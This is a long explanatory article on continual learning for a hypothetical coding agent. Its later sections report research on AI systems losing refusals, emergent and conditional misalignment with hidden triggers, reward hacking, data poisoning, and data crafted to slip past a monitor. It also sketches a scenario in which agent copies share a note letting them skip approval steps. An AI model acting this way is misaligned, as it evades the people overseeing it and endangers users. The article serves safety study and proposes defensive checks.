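The company may not be allowed to keep the projects, though. In their survey of continual learning for language models, Chen and colleagues call the privacy problem of storing raw examples unresolved. CodeBot's best examples are its customers' code, which a contract may forbid storing. A customer may also ask the company to delete its code, so the company has to know which customer each example came from. If the store is small, training also repeats each example many times, which makes the model more likely to memorize private code.

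The company could replay tasks it owns, or have the old checkpoint write new examples. Examples written by the model contain less private material, but they can include its mistakes and cover only what somebody thinks to ask for. Stored examples from either source need pruning, because replaying an outdated answer trains the agent to repeat it.

### Penalties on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the old data with a record of which weights matter. After the old task, the training software estimates how strongly each weight affects the model's answers. Training on the new task then reduces

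L(w) = L_new(w) + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ is its importance and λ is the strength of the penalty. (Many papers write λ/2, which only rescales λ.) The importance is a quantity called the Fisher information. It is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of the model's answers changes as the weight changes.

In the two-weight network, both parts of the old input are 1, so the weights are equally important and F₁ = F₂ = 1. With λ = 1, the loss is

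w₁² + (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²,

which is lowest at (0.5, 1). The old input now gives 1.5 instead of 2, and the new input gives 0.5 instead of 0, so the network fails both tasks a little. Changing λ only moves error from one task to the other, since the two errors always add up to 1.

The network reaches this compromise because the penalty treats each weight separately. The old output depends only on the sum of the weights, so lowering the first and raising the second by the same amount leaves it unchanged. A penalty that includes the link between them, (w₁ − 1 + w₂ − 1)², is zero for any such change. Minimizing the new task's loss plus this penalty gives (0, 2). But a model with a billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of weights, far too many to store, so EWC keeps only one importance score per weight.

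EWC needs no stored examples and doesn't slow down the finished model, but during training it has to store an importance score and the old value for every weight. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that EWC was less accurate than the paper's own method on three text-classification datasets where new categories arrived over time.

Lowering the learning rate is an even simpler way to restrain changes to the weights. In the two-weight network, it only slows the move toward (0, 1), and stopping halfway gives (0.5, 1), the same compromise as EWC. A team that tries EWC should therefore include a run with a low learning rate and no penalty. *RECALL* (2026) includes such a run in a robot study, using a constant learning rate a thousand times below the normal peak.

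### Gradient projection

The linked penalty works because it protects one direction, (1, 1), and lets the weights move in the other. Gradient projection has the same effect without storing every pair of weights. Before each step on the new task, the software removes the part of the gradient that would change the old output.

At (1, 1), the new task's gradient is (2, 0), which is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1). Only the (1, 1) part affects the old output. With that part removed, a step of size 0.25 against the remaining (1, −1) takes the weights to (0.75, 1.25), and the old output is still 2. Further steps lead to (0, 2) along the same path as replay, which took twice as many steps.

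For a language model, the general formula is

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg),

where g is the new gradient and the columns of U are the directions to protect. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, find these directions from small reference datasets, each of which covers one general ability, such as reasoning, coding or truthfulness. Every so many steps, the software computes the gradient on each dataset, discards near-duplicates and updates U.

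A small weight update Δ changes the error on a reference dataset by about g_ref · Δ, where g_ref is the gradient of that error. This product is zero when Δ is perpendicular to g_ref. The approximation is less accurate for larger updates, and it doesn't cover abilities that the reference datasets leave out.

Sun and colleagues developed the method for safety training. Across tests of safety and general ability, it raised the average gain from 34.0% to 42.7% for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, and from 19.7% to 33.0% for an 8-billion-weight Llama model. It needs far less old data than large-scale replay, but it also requires computing the reference gradients. Each protected direction contains one number for every weight being trained.

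Projection is a poor choice when an old answer has to change. Suppose the correct output for (1, 1) becomes 3. The gradient for that correction lies entirely along (1, 1), so projection removes all of it and the network cannot learn the new answer.

### Separate parameters

Developers can also freeze the model's existing weights and train an adapter, a small set of added weights, for each new task. In the two-weight network, an adapter of (−1, 0) added to the weights (1, 1) gives (0, 1) for the new task. The old task runs with the adapter switched off, so it still uses (1, 1), and the network gives the correct output for both tasks.

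This protects the old task only if the software switches the adapter off at the right time. If the adapter stays on, the old input gives 1, as it does after ordinary training. Many LoRA experiments train a single adapter and leave it on, which is one reason their models still forget.

Choosing an adapter is easy when each one belongs to a customer, because each request includes the customer's identity. It is harder when each adapter is for a kind of task, because the software then needs a router to pick one based on the request's content, and the router can pick the wrong one. Some requests also don't clearly belong to one task. For the input (1, 0.5), the original network gives 1.5 and the adapted one gives 0.5, and both may be wrong. A coding session can easily mix tasks too, starting with a database query and ending with a web page.

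Chen and colleagues point out that keeping adapters separate also limits how much training on one task can help with others. The number of adapters grows with the number of tasks, and developers may have to retrain them all when they replace the underlying model.

Memory layers automatically select which weights to train. Each layer has a large table of small weight vectors, called slots, and each token uses only the few slots that match it best. Suppose the two-weight network has a third weight, starting at 0, that is active for the new input but not for the old one. Training only that weight moves it to −1, so the output for the new input becomes 1 − 1 = 0 and the output for the old input stays at 2.

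Real slots are rarely so specific, because some also store general patterns such as grammar. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, therefore score each slot before training by

(share of this batch's lookups that go to the slot) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1)),

where B is the number of batches of general text kept for comparison and b is how many of them use the slot. With B = 1,000, a slot that gets 0.4% of the lookups and appears in nine comparison batches scores about 0.018. A slot that gets 2% of the lookups but appears in every comparison batch scores zero. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots.

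Lin and colleagues taught a 1.3-billion-weight model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, 71% with LoRA, and 11% when they trained 500 memory slots at a time. The last method taught the model at least as many of the new facts as the others did. It used a different training algorithm, but it also caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same one. Updating every slot that a batch touched still caused heavy forgetting.

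Most existing models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them after a model's main training and reports fast learning with minimal forgetting. Both papers mainly tested models on factual questions, so it is less clear whether a few slots could hold a new skill, such as using an unfamiliar programming language.

### Learning from the agent's own attempts

There are often several good ways to do a new task, and some of them disturb a model's other abilities less than others. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure of drift in Paula and colleagues' experiment, compares two sets of answer probabilities, P and Q:

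KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

The sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same, and large if answers that are likely under P are unlikely under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose CodeBot handles a certain bug by patching one function 60% of the time and rewriting the whole file 10% of the time, and fails the tests the other 30%. Reinforcement learning that removes the failures and keeps the two successful fixes in the same proportion would lead to 86% patches and 14% rewrites. If CodeBot instead learns to imitate an engineer who always rewrites the file, it will rewrite the file every time. Both new versions always pass the tests, but the first has a KL divergence of only 0.36 nats from the old CodeBot, while the second has 2.30.

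In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this explains why reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. At the same level of success on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities than those trained by imitation. The reward depended only on success or failure, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model.

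To test the explanation, they trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones. The network answered by naming a digit, and any even digit was correct for an even image. It had also learned to recognize clothes, and they measured how much of that ability it lost. KL divergence, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for the distance the weights had moved, weighted by importance as in EWC. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

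The training examples seem to affect forgetting more than the algorithm does. When the researchers chose correct digit labels as close as possible to what the network already predicted, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. A team that has only examples to imitate can likewise prefer correct solutions that the current model was already likely to produce.

Other evidence for the link between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning changed models less and caused less forgetting, but the correlation was only 0.52, and some models changed more yet forgot less. Still, developers can calculate KL divergence from new sessions without any old data.

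On-policy training does not solve the two-weight problem, because the new task has only one correct output and the weights still end at (0, 1). If any output up to 0.5 counted as correct, a method that changes the weights no more than necessary would stop at (0.5, 1) and do less damage to the old task. On-policy training can reduce forgetting without eliminating it. This is consistent with the loss of about 18 points that Luo and colleagues found in image models after reinforcement learning.

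CodeBot's live training is already on-policy, so it gets this benefit without extra work. In other settings, on-policy training needs a reward and usually many attempts at each task.

### Self-distillation

Companies often have good examples but no reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, make training on such examples on-policy by using one model in two roles. The teacher sees the task and an expert's solution. The student sees only the task. Training has three steps:

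1. The student attempts the task.
2. At each token of that attempt, the software compares the student's probabilities with those of the teacher.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

Cursor used much the same idea when it inserted hints at Composer's faulty tool calls.

Self-distillation works only if the model can use the example it is shown. On a test of tool use, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the tasks alone and 100% with an expert's solution in its context. The model with the solution in its context, which serves as the teacher, was also only 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by ordinary imitation. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a single model on science, tool use and medicine in turn, it kept its earlier skills with self-distillation, but with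 ordinary imitation those skills got worse each time the task changed.

They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Direct questions, all details right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles themselves | 9% | 7% |
| Imitating question-and-answer pairs | 80% | 80% |
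| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article always supplied | 91% | 100% |

These results look much better than those from the Wikipedia test in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, where self-distillation halved the score on unchanged facts. The Wikipedia test applied three updates and checked neighboring facts, while this test taught a single set of new facts. Looking up the right article still worked best in this test, which supports keeping facts in a store where the agent can retrieve them reliably.

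Self-distillation can also preserve a model's tendency to reason before it answers. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical answers without worked steps, ordinary imitation shortened its responses and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7%.

The method takes about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary imitation and four times as long. Its results also depend on the size of the model. On the science questions, a 3-billion-weight model did worse than with imitation, while the 7- and 14-billion-weight models did better by four and seven points, respectively. Students sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" although they were given no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly fixed this. The method also didn't work well for teaching step-by-step reasoning to a model that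 doesn't already use it.

### Google's sleep framework

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on October 27, 2026, presents a method that combines several of these ideas. "Sleep" here means a period when the model takes in little or no new data and trains on text it has written itself. Behrouz and colleagues describe the details in their June paper.

The model has blocks of weights that update at different rates. A fast block might change ten times before a slower one changes once, and without protection each change could overwrite what the block had learned. Sleep therefore comes just before a fast block's update:

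1. **Compute.** The software works out the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. **Consolidate.** It adds a small set of weights to the slower block. The current model is the teacher, and the student is a copy with the new fast weights and the added slow ones. Training changes only the added weights, until the student's answers match the teacher's. The student also earns a reward for continuing the teacher's texts as the teacher did.
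3. **Update.** The software applies the fast block's new weights, clears any temporary weights that earlier rounds had added there, and switches on the new ones in the slower block.
4. **Dream.** The model writes practice material about what it has recently learned, mixing in unrelated knowledge. The software selects promising pieces, fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the model for pieces that improved the copy's test score.

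In the two-weight network, the planned update changes the weights from (1, 1) to (0, 1). On the old input, the teacher outputs 2 and the student outputs 1. A spare weight on the second input, trained to close that gap, rises from 0 to 1. Applying both changes gives (0, 2). This works only if the model produces the old input during sleep, so an ability that never appears in the model's own text is not protected.

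The most direct evidence on forgetting comes from a translation experiment. Behrouz and colleagues gave models material on two unfamiliar languages, one after the other. A model with three levels of consolidation translated almost as well as when it learned each language alone. A model that kept the material only in its context lost most of what it had gained.

Dreaming seems to matter more for learning facts. After training on 200 passages, the best version answered 46.2% of questions about them without seeing the text. Without dreaming, the score was 36.2%. The model scored 31.9% before training, and SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data, scored 43.2%. On a math competition, adding new weights during consolidation raised the score by only one point, from 78.2% to 79.2%.

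The full method needs a model with blocks that update at different rates, so few companies could add it to an existing agent. The model also needs room to grow, so Behrouz and colleagues suggest building in spare weights from the start and switching them on as needed, but a system that sleeps hundreds of times may use them up. While one copy sleeps, users can keep working with the previous checkpoint, which leaves time to test the new one before it goes live.

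Leiphone's *强化学习大本营新作*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes a similar division of labor in reinforcement learning. FAME, a system from the University of Alberta, has a fast learner and a slow one. For each new task, a statistical test determines whether the fast learner starts from the slow learner's policy, from the previous task's policy or from scratch. The slow learner then absorbs what the fast one learned while minimizing forgetting, giving most weight to situations that were common in the old tasks. FAME did better than the alternatives on video games and robot tasks, and its lead grew as more tasks arrived.

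### A test on factory data

Most of these experiments use a handful of tasks in an order the researchers chose. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) instead uses five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. New configurations kept entering production while old ones stayed in use, so the prediction models had to learn the new ones without getting worse at the old ones. The machines produce too much sensor data for a factory to keep all of it and retrain on it repeatedly.

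Continual-learning methods predicted better than the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning, methods for adapting to new data, and a separate model for each configuration. They also reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40%. Separate models cannot forget, so the continual methods probably beat them by applying what they had learned from one configuration to another. Some of the savings may come from the study's use of robust optimization, which looks for decisions that still work well when predictions are wrong. The study's models only make predictions, whereas an agent's actions also change the data it will learn from.

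*InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for visual inspection, where a model looks for defective parts, shows that results depend on the order in which products arrive. It also warns that public datasets only partly reflect real production lines. In *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), also on visual inspection, a system with a frozen network forgot nothing on a standard test, and one with replay forgot very little. A third system improved on its earlier tasks but was hardly better than chance at finding defects, so a low forgetting score means little unless the model also learned the task well.

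### Choosing a method

A team usually can't use several of these methods because of limits on the data it is allowed to store or the feedback it has, but it can combine the rest. For example, CodeBot's developers could keep their on-policy loop, add old tasks from projects the company owns, and give a customer with unusual needs a separate adapter. No experiment has compared all the methods on one deployed agent, so the table relies partly on judgment.

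| Situation | Method to try first | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team may keep old examples or tasks | Replay, starting at 1–2% of the old data and 5–10% for math and code | Storage and extra training | Private or outdated examples |
| The agent's attempts earn a trustworthy reward | On-policy reinforcement learning, with replay of old tasks if possible | Many attempts | Some forgetting remains |
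| Good examples but no reward, and a model of about 7 billion weights or more | Self-distillation | About 2.5 times the computing of imitation | Copied phrases; damage to related facts |
| A few known abilities must stay fixed, and only small samples of them are available | Gradient projection | Regular reference gradients | Blocks corrections to those abilities |
| Customers or tasks that the software can identify reliably | One adapter for each | Storage that grows with their number | The wrong adapter; little shared learning |
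| Many separate facts that have to go into the weights | Sparse memory layers | A change to the model's design | Little evidence on skills |
| No old data, but importance scores from earlier training | Elastic weight consolidation | A score and an old value for every weight | A compromise that fails both tasks a little |
| A new model that must absorb knowledge over a long life | The sleep framework | A new design, spare weights and time offline | No evidence yet from deployed agents |

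## Checking that safe conduct and goals survive the updates

An update can improve CodeBot's code and preserve all its old abilities, but still make it more willing to write malware. Tests of skill don't reveal this, since an agent that no longer refuses harmful requests can still write database queries as well as before. Researchers have measured this kind of safety loss in agents that learn by updating their weights and in agents that only keep notes. They have much less evidence on whether continual learning can change an agent's goals.

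### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning can undo a language model's safety training even when nobody intends it to. Ten examples chosen to do harm were enough to undo it, and ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for the harmless examples that weaken safety training the most.

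Researchers trained three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on general instructions, then school math, then medical exam questions, then reading comprehension. After each stage, they sent the models harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and measured how often the models complied. Before this training, the Qwen2.5 and Llama models had complied with 2–3% of these requests. With ordinary training, the average compliance rate over the four stages was 37% for Qwen2.5 and 44% for Llama.

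Bach and colleagues suspected that the examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, were undoing the safety training. A safety-trained model tends to explain itself, so a one-word exam answer is far from what it would have written. Learning to give that answer takes a large change to the weights, and such changes seem to pull the model back toward its behavior before safety training. Their method computes the gradient for each example in a batch, trains on the 20% whose gradient sizes are closest to the median, and discards the rest.

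The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

| Training method | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| A random fifth of the examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA, which keeps each task's changes in separate directions | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
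| The fifth with middling gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The random fifth shows that training on less data explains only part of the improvement. Elastic weight consolidation barely helped the Llama model. On HarmBench, a broader collection of attacks, the rate was 31% with elastic weight consolidation, slightly worse than the 28% with ordinary training, while selecting examples brought it down to 5%. Developers therefore can't assume that a method for preserving skills also preserves refusals.

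Selecting examples kept average task scores about the same as ordinary training for Llama and raised them by two and four points for the two Qwen models, but it needed 51% more computing. Training on the smallest gradients was safer still, with success rates between 3% and 13%, but it lowered task scores by another 0.8 to 1.9 points.

Even with selection, the Qwen2.5 and Llama models complied several times as often as they had originally. Llama's average of 18.3% has a standard deviation of 17.3 points, mostly because the stages differed, so some of its checkpoints must have been far less safe than the average suggests.

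One explanation for such jumps is that refusals hold within a region of weight settings, called a safety basin, that has sharp edges. A small update changes little well inside the basin but can remove most refusals near the edge. To estimate the remaining margin, developers can nudge a checkpoint's weights in many random directions and send harmful requests to each altered copy. After Bach and colleagues trained models on general instructions alone, those that learned from the largest gradients kept 62–72% of their original margin, and those that learned from mid-sized gradients kept 83–88%. They used 100 directions, which is a lot of testing for an agent on a five-hour cycle. They also trained only by imitation, so their figures may not carry over to CodeBot's reinforcement learning.

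Developers can also repeat the safety training after each update, although the agent can lose some of its abilities as a result. Sun and colleagues designed a gradient projection that limits this loss, but in this form it wouldn't protect refusals while CodeBot learns a new library. Developers could try to protect them by using refusals as the reference data, but Sun and colleagues did not try this.

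Their average gains also need careful interpretation, because each is the mean percentage change across ten very different tests. One is SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that their Qwen model rarely gets right. The model scored 3.3% before safety training, 0.5% after ordinary safety training and 3.0% after training with projection. This test accounts for about 7.5 points of the 8.8-point difference between Qwen's average gains with and without projection. Excluding SimpleQA, the Qwen averages are nearly equal, and the Llama model does slightly better without projection.

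The case for projection is stronger on other measures. Qwen's score for following instructions fell from 64% to 52% in ordinary safety training but stayed at 64% with projection, and it refused harmful requests just as well. For Llama, the benefit came with some loss of safety, with one score falling from 59% to 46%. In the imitation stage, training took just under three hours with projection, just under two with ordinary safety training, and just over four when the researchers mixed in general data.

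### Agents that became less safe by improving themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for harmful changes that result from an agent's own efforts to improve. These changes can happen without anyone attacking the agent or feeding it unsafe data. The researchers looked for them in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which its parts do their work).

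Updating an agent's weights can make it less safe. In Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Every version researchers tested became less safe, although its self-made data contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Some of the models started from base models, which probably had little safety training to lose. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practicing tasks it has failed, changed more visibly. After training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

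An agent's saved notes can weaken its refusals even when its weights don't change. SE-Agent, running on a 480-billion-parameter coding model, worked through a set of software bugs three times and wrote down strategies. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A team that chooses notes over training for safety reasons therefore still has to test whether the agent refuses harmful requests.

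An agent can also learn the wrong shortcut from its memory. The researchers wrote 40 histories in which one kind of response had earned good ratings, then gave seven leading models a case where that response would do harm. In one case, an assistant whose soothing replies had been rated highly told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The models chose the harmful response 71.8% of the time on average, and never without the histories. Because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, this figure measures how easily the models can go wrong and is little guide to how often they would.

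They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, testing the agent on ten queries every ten rounds. Its conduct held steady until round 50. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it, and at round 60 its safety collapsed. Ten queries give only a rough measurement, but the timing suggests that one highly rated mistake was enough to cause the collapse.

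**Tools.** In one test, agents built on eight leading models solved a harmless task, for which they could write a tool, and then a similar task with a security risk. For example, an agent might write a tool for unpacking archives and reuse it on an archive built to write files outside its folder. On average, 65.5% of the runs were unsafe. In another test, agents packaged code from the internet as tools, and even the best model refused only 7.3% of projects with hidden malicious code. The results show that the agents were careless, but neither test includes a comparison from before they started collecting tools, so it isn't clear whether they had become less safe.

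AFlow, a program that rearranges an agent's steps to raise its score, optimized a coding agent over 20 rounds. The winning workflow generated three solutions and picked the best. It looked harmless, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If the selection step always picks a working program over a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. With independent attempts, that would happen 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%.

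The researchers tried quick remedies for most of these problems. They gave the self-trained model a short round of safety training, told agents to treat memories as references instead of rules, and added safety instructions for judging outside code and for choosing between solutions.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7B) | Safe responses | – | 59.5% | 62.8% |
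| Memory of strategies | Refusals of harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of rated cases | Harmful choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools the agent wrote | Unsafe runs | – | 65.5% | – |
| Tools from the internet, best model | Refusals of malicious code | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Every remedy helped, but none restored an agent to its earlier level of safety. Most were one or two sentences of instruction, so the results are better evidence about simple fixes than about what a determined team could achieve.

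### Narrow training, broad changes

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, a broad change in conduct that results from narrow training.

Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer a reason. A model can fit the bad examples by behaving badly only on that subject or in general. They found that general misbehavior fits the training data with lower error and is more stable when the model's internal state changes slightly. They had to add a KL penalty to get the model to misbehave only on that subject.

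This matters for agents that learn from a reward, because cheating to get the reward is also a narrow bad habit. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that learning to hack rewards during realistic reinforcement learning could produce broad misalignment, including attempts at sabotage. A reward hack in live training could therefore do more harm than a few unfinished edits.

The usual remedies can hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When they asked it everyday questions, such as how to make a quick buck, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a string in a Python program, 22% of the answers were misaligned with 20% insecure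 code in the mix, and 25% with 90%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 31% and 43%.

Other subjects can act as cues. After training on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

Further training on good examples doesn't reliably remove the problem. In an earlier experiment, 200 harmless samples reportedly suppressed the misalignment completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on up to 10,000, and the models could still misbehave when a prompt looked like code, even if they passed the standard questions.

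Inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training its own models, has a similar weakness. Developers add a statement to the training prompts that the bad behavior is acceptable in that context, so that the model doesn't adopt it everywhere. After training, statements of a similar form became cues for misalignment, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own outputs, so the risk may be smaller for on-policy loops like Composer's.

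The Python format is a common cue for a coding agent, because almost everything it sees looks like code. Suppose CodeBot misbehaves in 22% of code-like sessions and never otherwise. A safety test in which 2% of the questions look like code would show a misbehavior rate of about 0.4%. If 95% of CodeBot's live work involves code, customers would encounter the problem in about 21% of sessions.

Developers have more control over such influences before release, when they can drop a training task that rewards cheating and add examples of good conduct. After release, users choose the tasks, and their reactions supply the reward. Some jobs reward bad habits. Staff who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople can become more manipulative. An agent that learns from such work could plausibly pick up the same habits, although the comparison with people is only suggestive.

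### What data screening misses

A company can screen live sessions before training on them, but data that passes may still be unsafe. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practice against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker an advantage, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defenses. An outsider who sends sessions to CodeBot would normally have no copy of its monitor to practice on.

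Another weakness of screening is that an example's effect can depend on the rest of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied data poisoned to plant a hidden behavior. A model trained only on the poisoned examples learned little or none of the behavior. When the researchers added clean examples of the same kind of task, the model learned to show the behavior when the prompt contained a certain feature. In a harmless demonstration where the planted behavior was answering in German, the model went from never doing so to doing so in most replies to such prompts. When the planted behavior was misaligned, the rate rose only from about 7% to 16%.

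Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine an ordinary task with the unusual feature, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with the behavior. The clean examples show the task without the behavior, so the model links the behavior to the feature. If one customer's sessions are poisoned, a company that learns from live use still has plenty of clean examples from everyone else. If its engineers train a test model on the suspicious sessions alone, the test may find nothing. The researchers worked with small models and data they had built themselves, so it isn't clear how strong the effect would be in a large commercial agent.

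In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for owls, by training on data written by another model that has the trait, even though the data has no visible connection to it. Anthropic concluded that filtering may be insufficient to prevent this, even in principle, because the signal seems to lie in subtle statistical patterns rather than in the content. The effect generally requires both models to share the same starting point. Successive checkpoints of one agent do share it, so harmless-looking examples that an old checkpoint writes for replay could pass its faults to the next one.

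### Could the agent's goals change?

Some safety researchers expect continual learning to change agents' goals as well as their behavior. They base this on the experiments above and on comparisons with people, and have not yet shown such a change in goals in a deployed agent.

The simplest route is generalization that the developers don't control. If CodeBot's customers reward it for closing tickets quickly, training may make it better at closing tickets, or it may give it the goal of closing them, even when the bugs remain. Both versions score well during training. Training on tasks that take weeks might strengthen this tendency, because it rewards an agent for sticking to a goal and finding ways around obstacles.

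An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for coming to see one's old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. People do this when they move from everyday morality to utilitarianism, and it can lead them to wider compassion or to monstrous conclusions. An agent that keeps learning can store such a conclusion and build on it later.

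Goals could spread between copies of an agent that share a memory or a set of weights. Suppose one copy of CodeBot decides that approval steps exist to protect beginners, and that its own users are experts. It saves a note that it may skip the approvals, and by evening every copy that reads the team's shared memory has the same idea. The safety researcher Alex Mallen argues that some values are especially likely to spread this way. Unlike an agent that only wants to finish today's task, one that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on to later copies. According to the writer Adele Lopez, some chatbot personas have already spread through people, by persuading users to post prompts that others could use to recreate them.

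Researchers disagree most about whether reflection will lead an agent to question its goals. Some argue that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and that developers can try to build agents that don't question their instructions. Others reply that planning constantly involves asking whether a subgoal is worthwhile, and that this habit may extend to larger aims. Thorough training in good character might keep reflection from overturning an agent's values.

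A more practical objection is that companies can avoid the worst cases. These risks are all smaller when updates are limited in size and people can understand them, and developers have good reasons not to sell agents whose weights can drift without limit. But agents with downloadable weights will probably learn without such limits once the methods are common, and competition could push other companies to follow.

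Shao and colleagues' memory experiments give some support to the argument about stored conclusions, because experience changed an agent's conduct without any training. But giving too many refunds is a much smaller change than acquiring a new goal. The claim about influence-seeking values has weaker support because it assumes that agents will develop such values.

Continual learning might also make agents safer. If memories are in plain language, a person or a monitoring program can read what the agent has learned and delete what looks wrong. An honest agent with a record of its past actions could also explain them better. But reading the memories won't always reveal a problem. In the customer-service simulation, each record could look like an ordinary case of a satisfied customer, and the harmful rule appeared only when the agent drew a lesson from the records.

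Continual learning might also let developers correct faults faster, since they could retrain an agent soon after noticing a problem. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* gives some reason for optimism. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce 10 measured failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved general ability. However, Anthropic notes that the team did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That is the main question for CodeBot, because its next round of training may begin within hours.

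### Checks after an update

No single test covers all of these risks. The following checks catch different ones, and each has gaps.

1. **Repeat the refusal tests on every checkpoint.** Compare the results with the first release as well as the last update, and include harmless requests that sound dangerous, since an agent that refuses everything would pass otherwise. Even if an agent passes 300 tests in a row, it could still fail 1% of the time, because an agent with that failure rate gets through 300 tests about 5% of the time. These tests also miss harm that nobody asks for, such as an insecure line in an ordinary program.
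2. **Ask the safety questions in the agent's working format.** Use its normal instructions, tools and files, and borrow subjects and phrases from the latest training data. This can expose conditional misalignment, but it will probably miss a hidden trigger that an attacker chose.
3. **Test the whole agent, with its memory and workflow.** Run the same tests with an empty memory and with a copy of the real one to see what experience has changed. It is hard to recreate months of experience for a test, and the next well-rated mistake may come an hour later.
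4. **Train a comparison copy on harmless data of the same kind, and test ability as well as conduct.** *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for emergent misalignment, recommends such controls because a confused model can look like a malicious one. It also shows that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways, so the developers should read the bad answers too. A small sample may contain none of the rare, serious ones.
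5. **Screen the training data, then test a model trained on the full mixture.** Testing the mixture allows for effects that appear only when examples combine. It can still miss data that someone has tuned to pass, and traits that leave no visible mark.
6. **Compare the model's internal activity before and after the update.** *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the difference on the first few tokens of random text carries information about what the model was trained on. When the researchers added that difference back into the model's activity, it wrote text resembling the training data. This could reveal a subject that nobody meant to teach. It may work less well for an update that covers many subjects, and it doesn't show whether the model will misuse what it learned.
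7. **Read new memories before other copies can use them.** This can stop an openly bad rule from spreading. It will miss a rule that the agent infers from many innocent records, and it doesn't help with changes to the weights.

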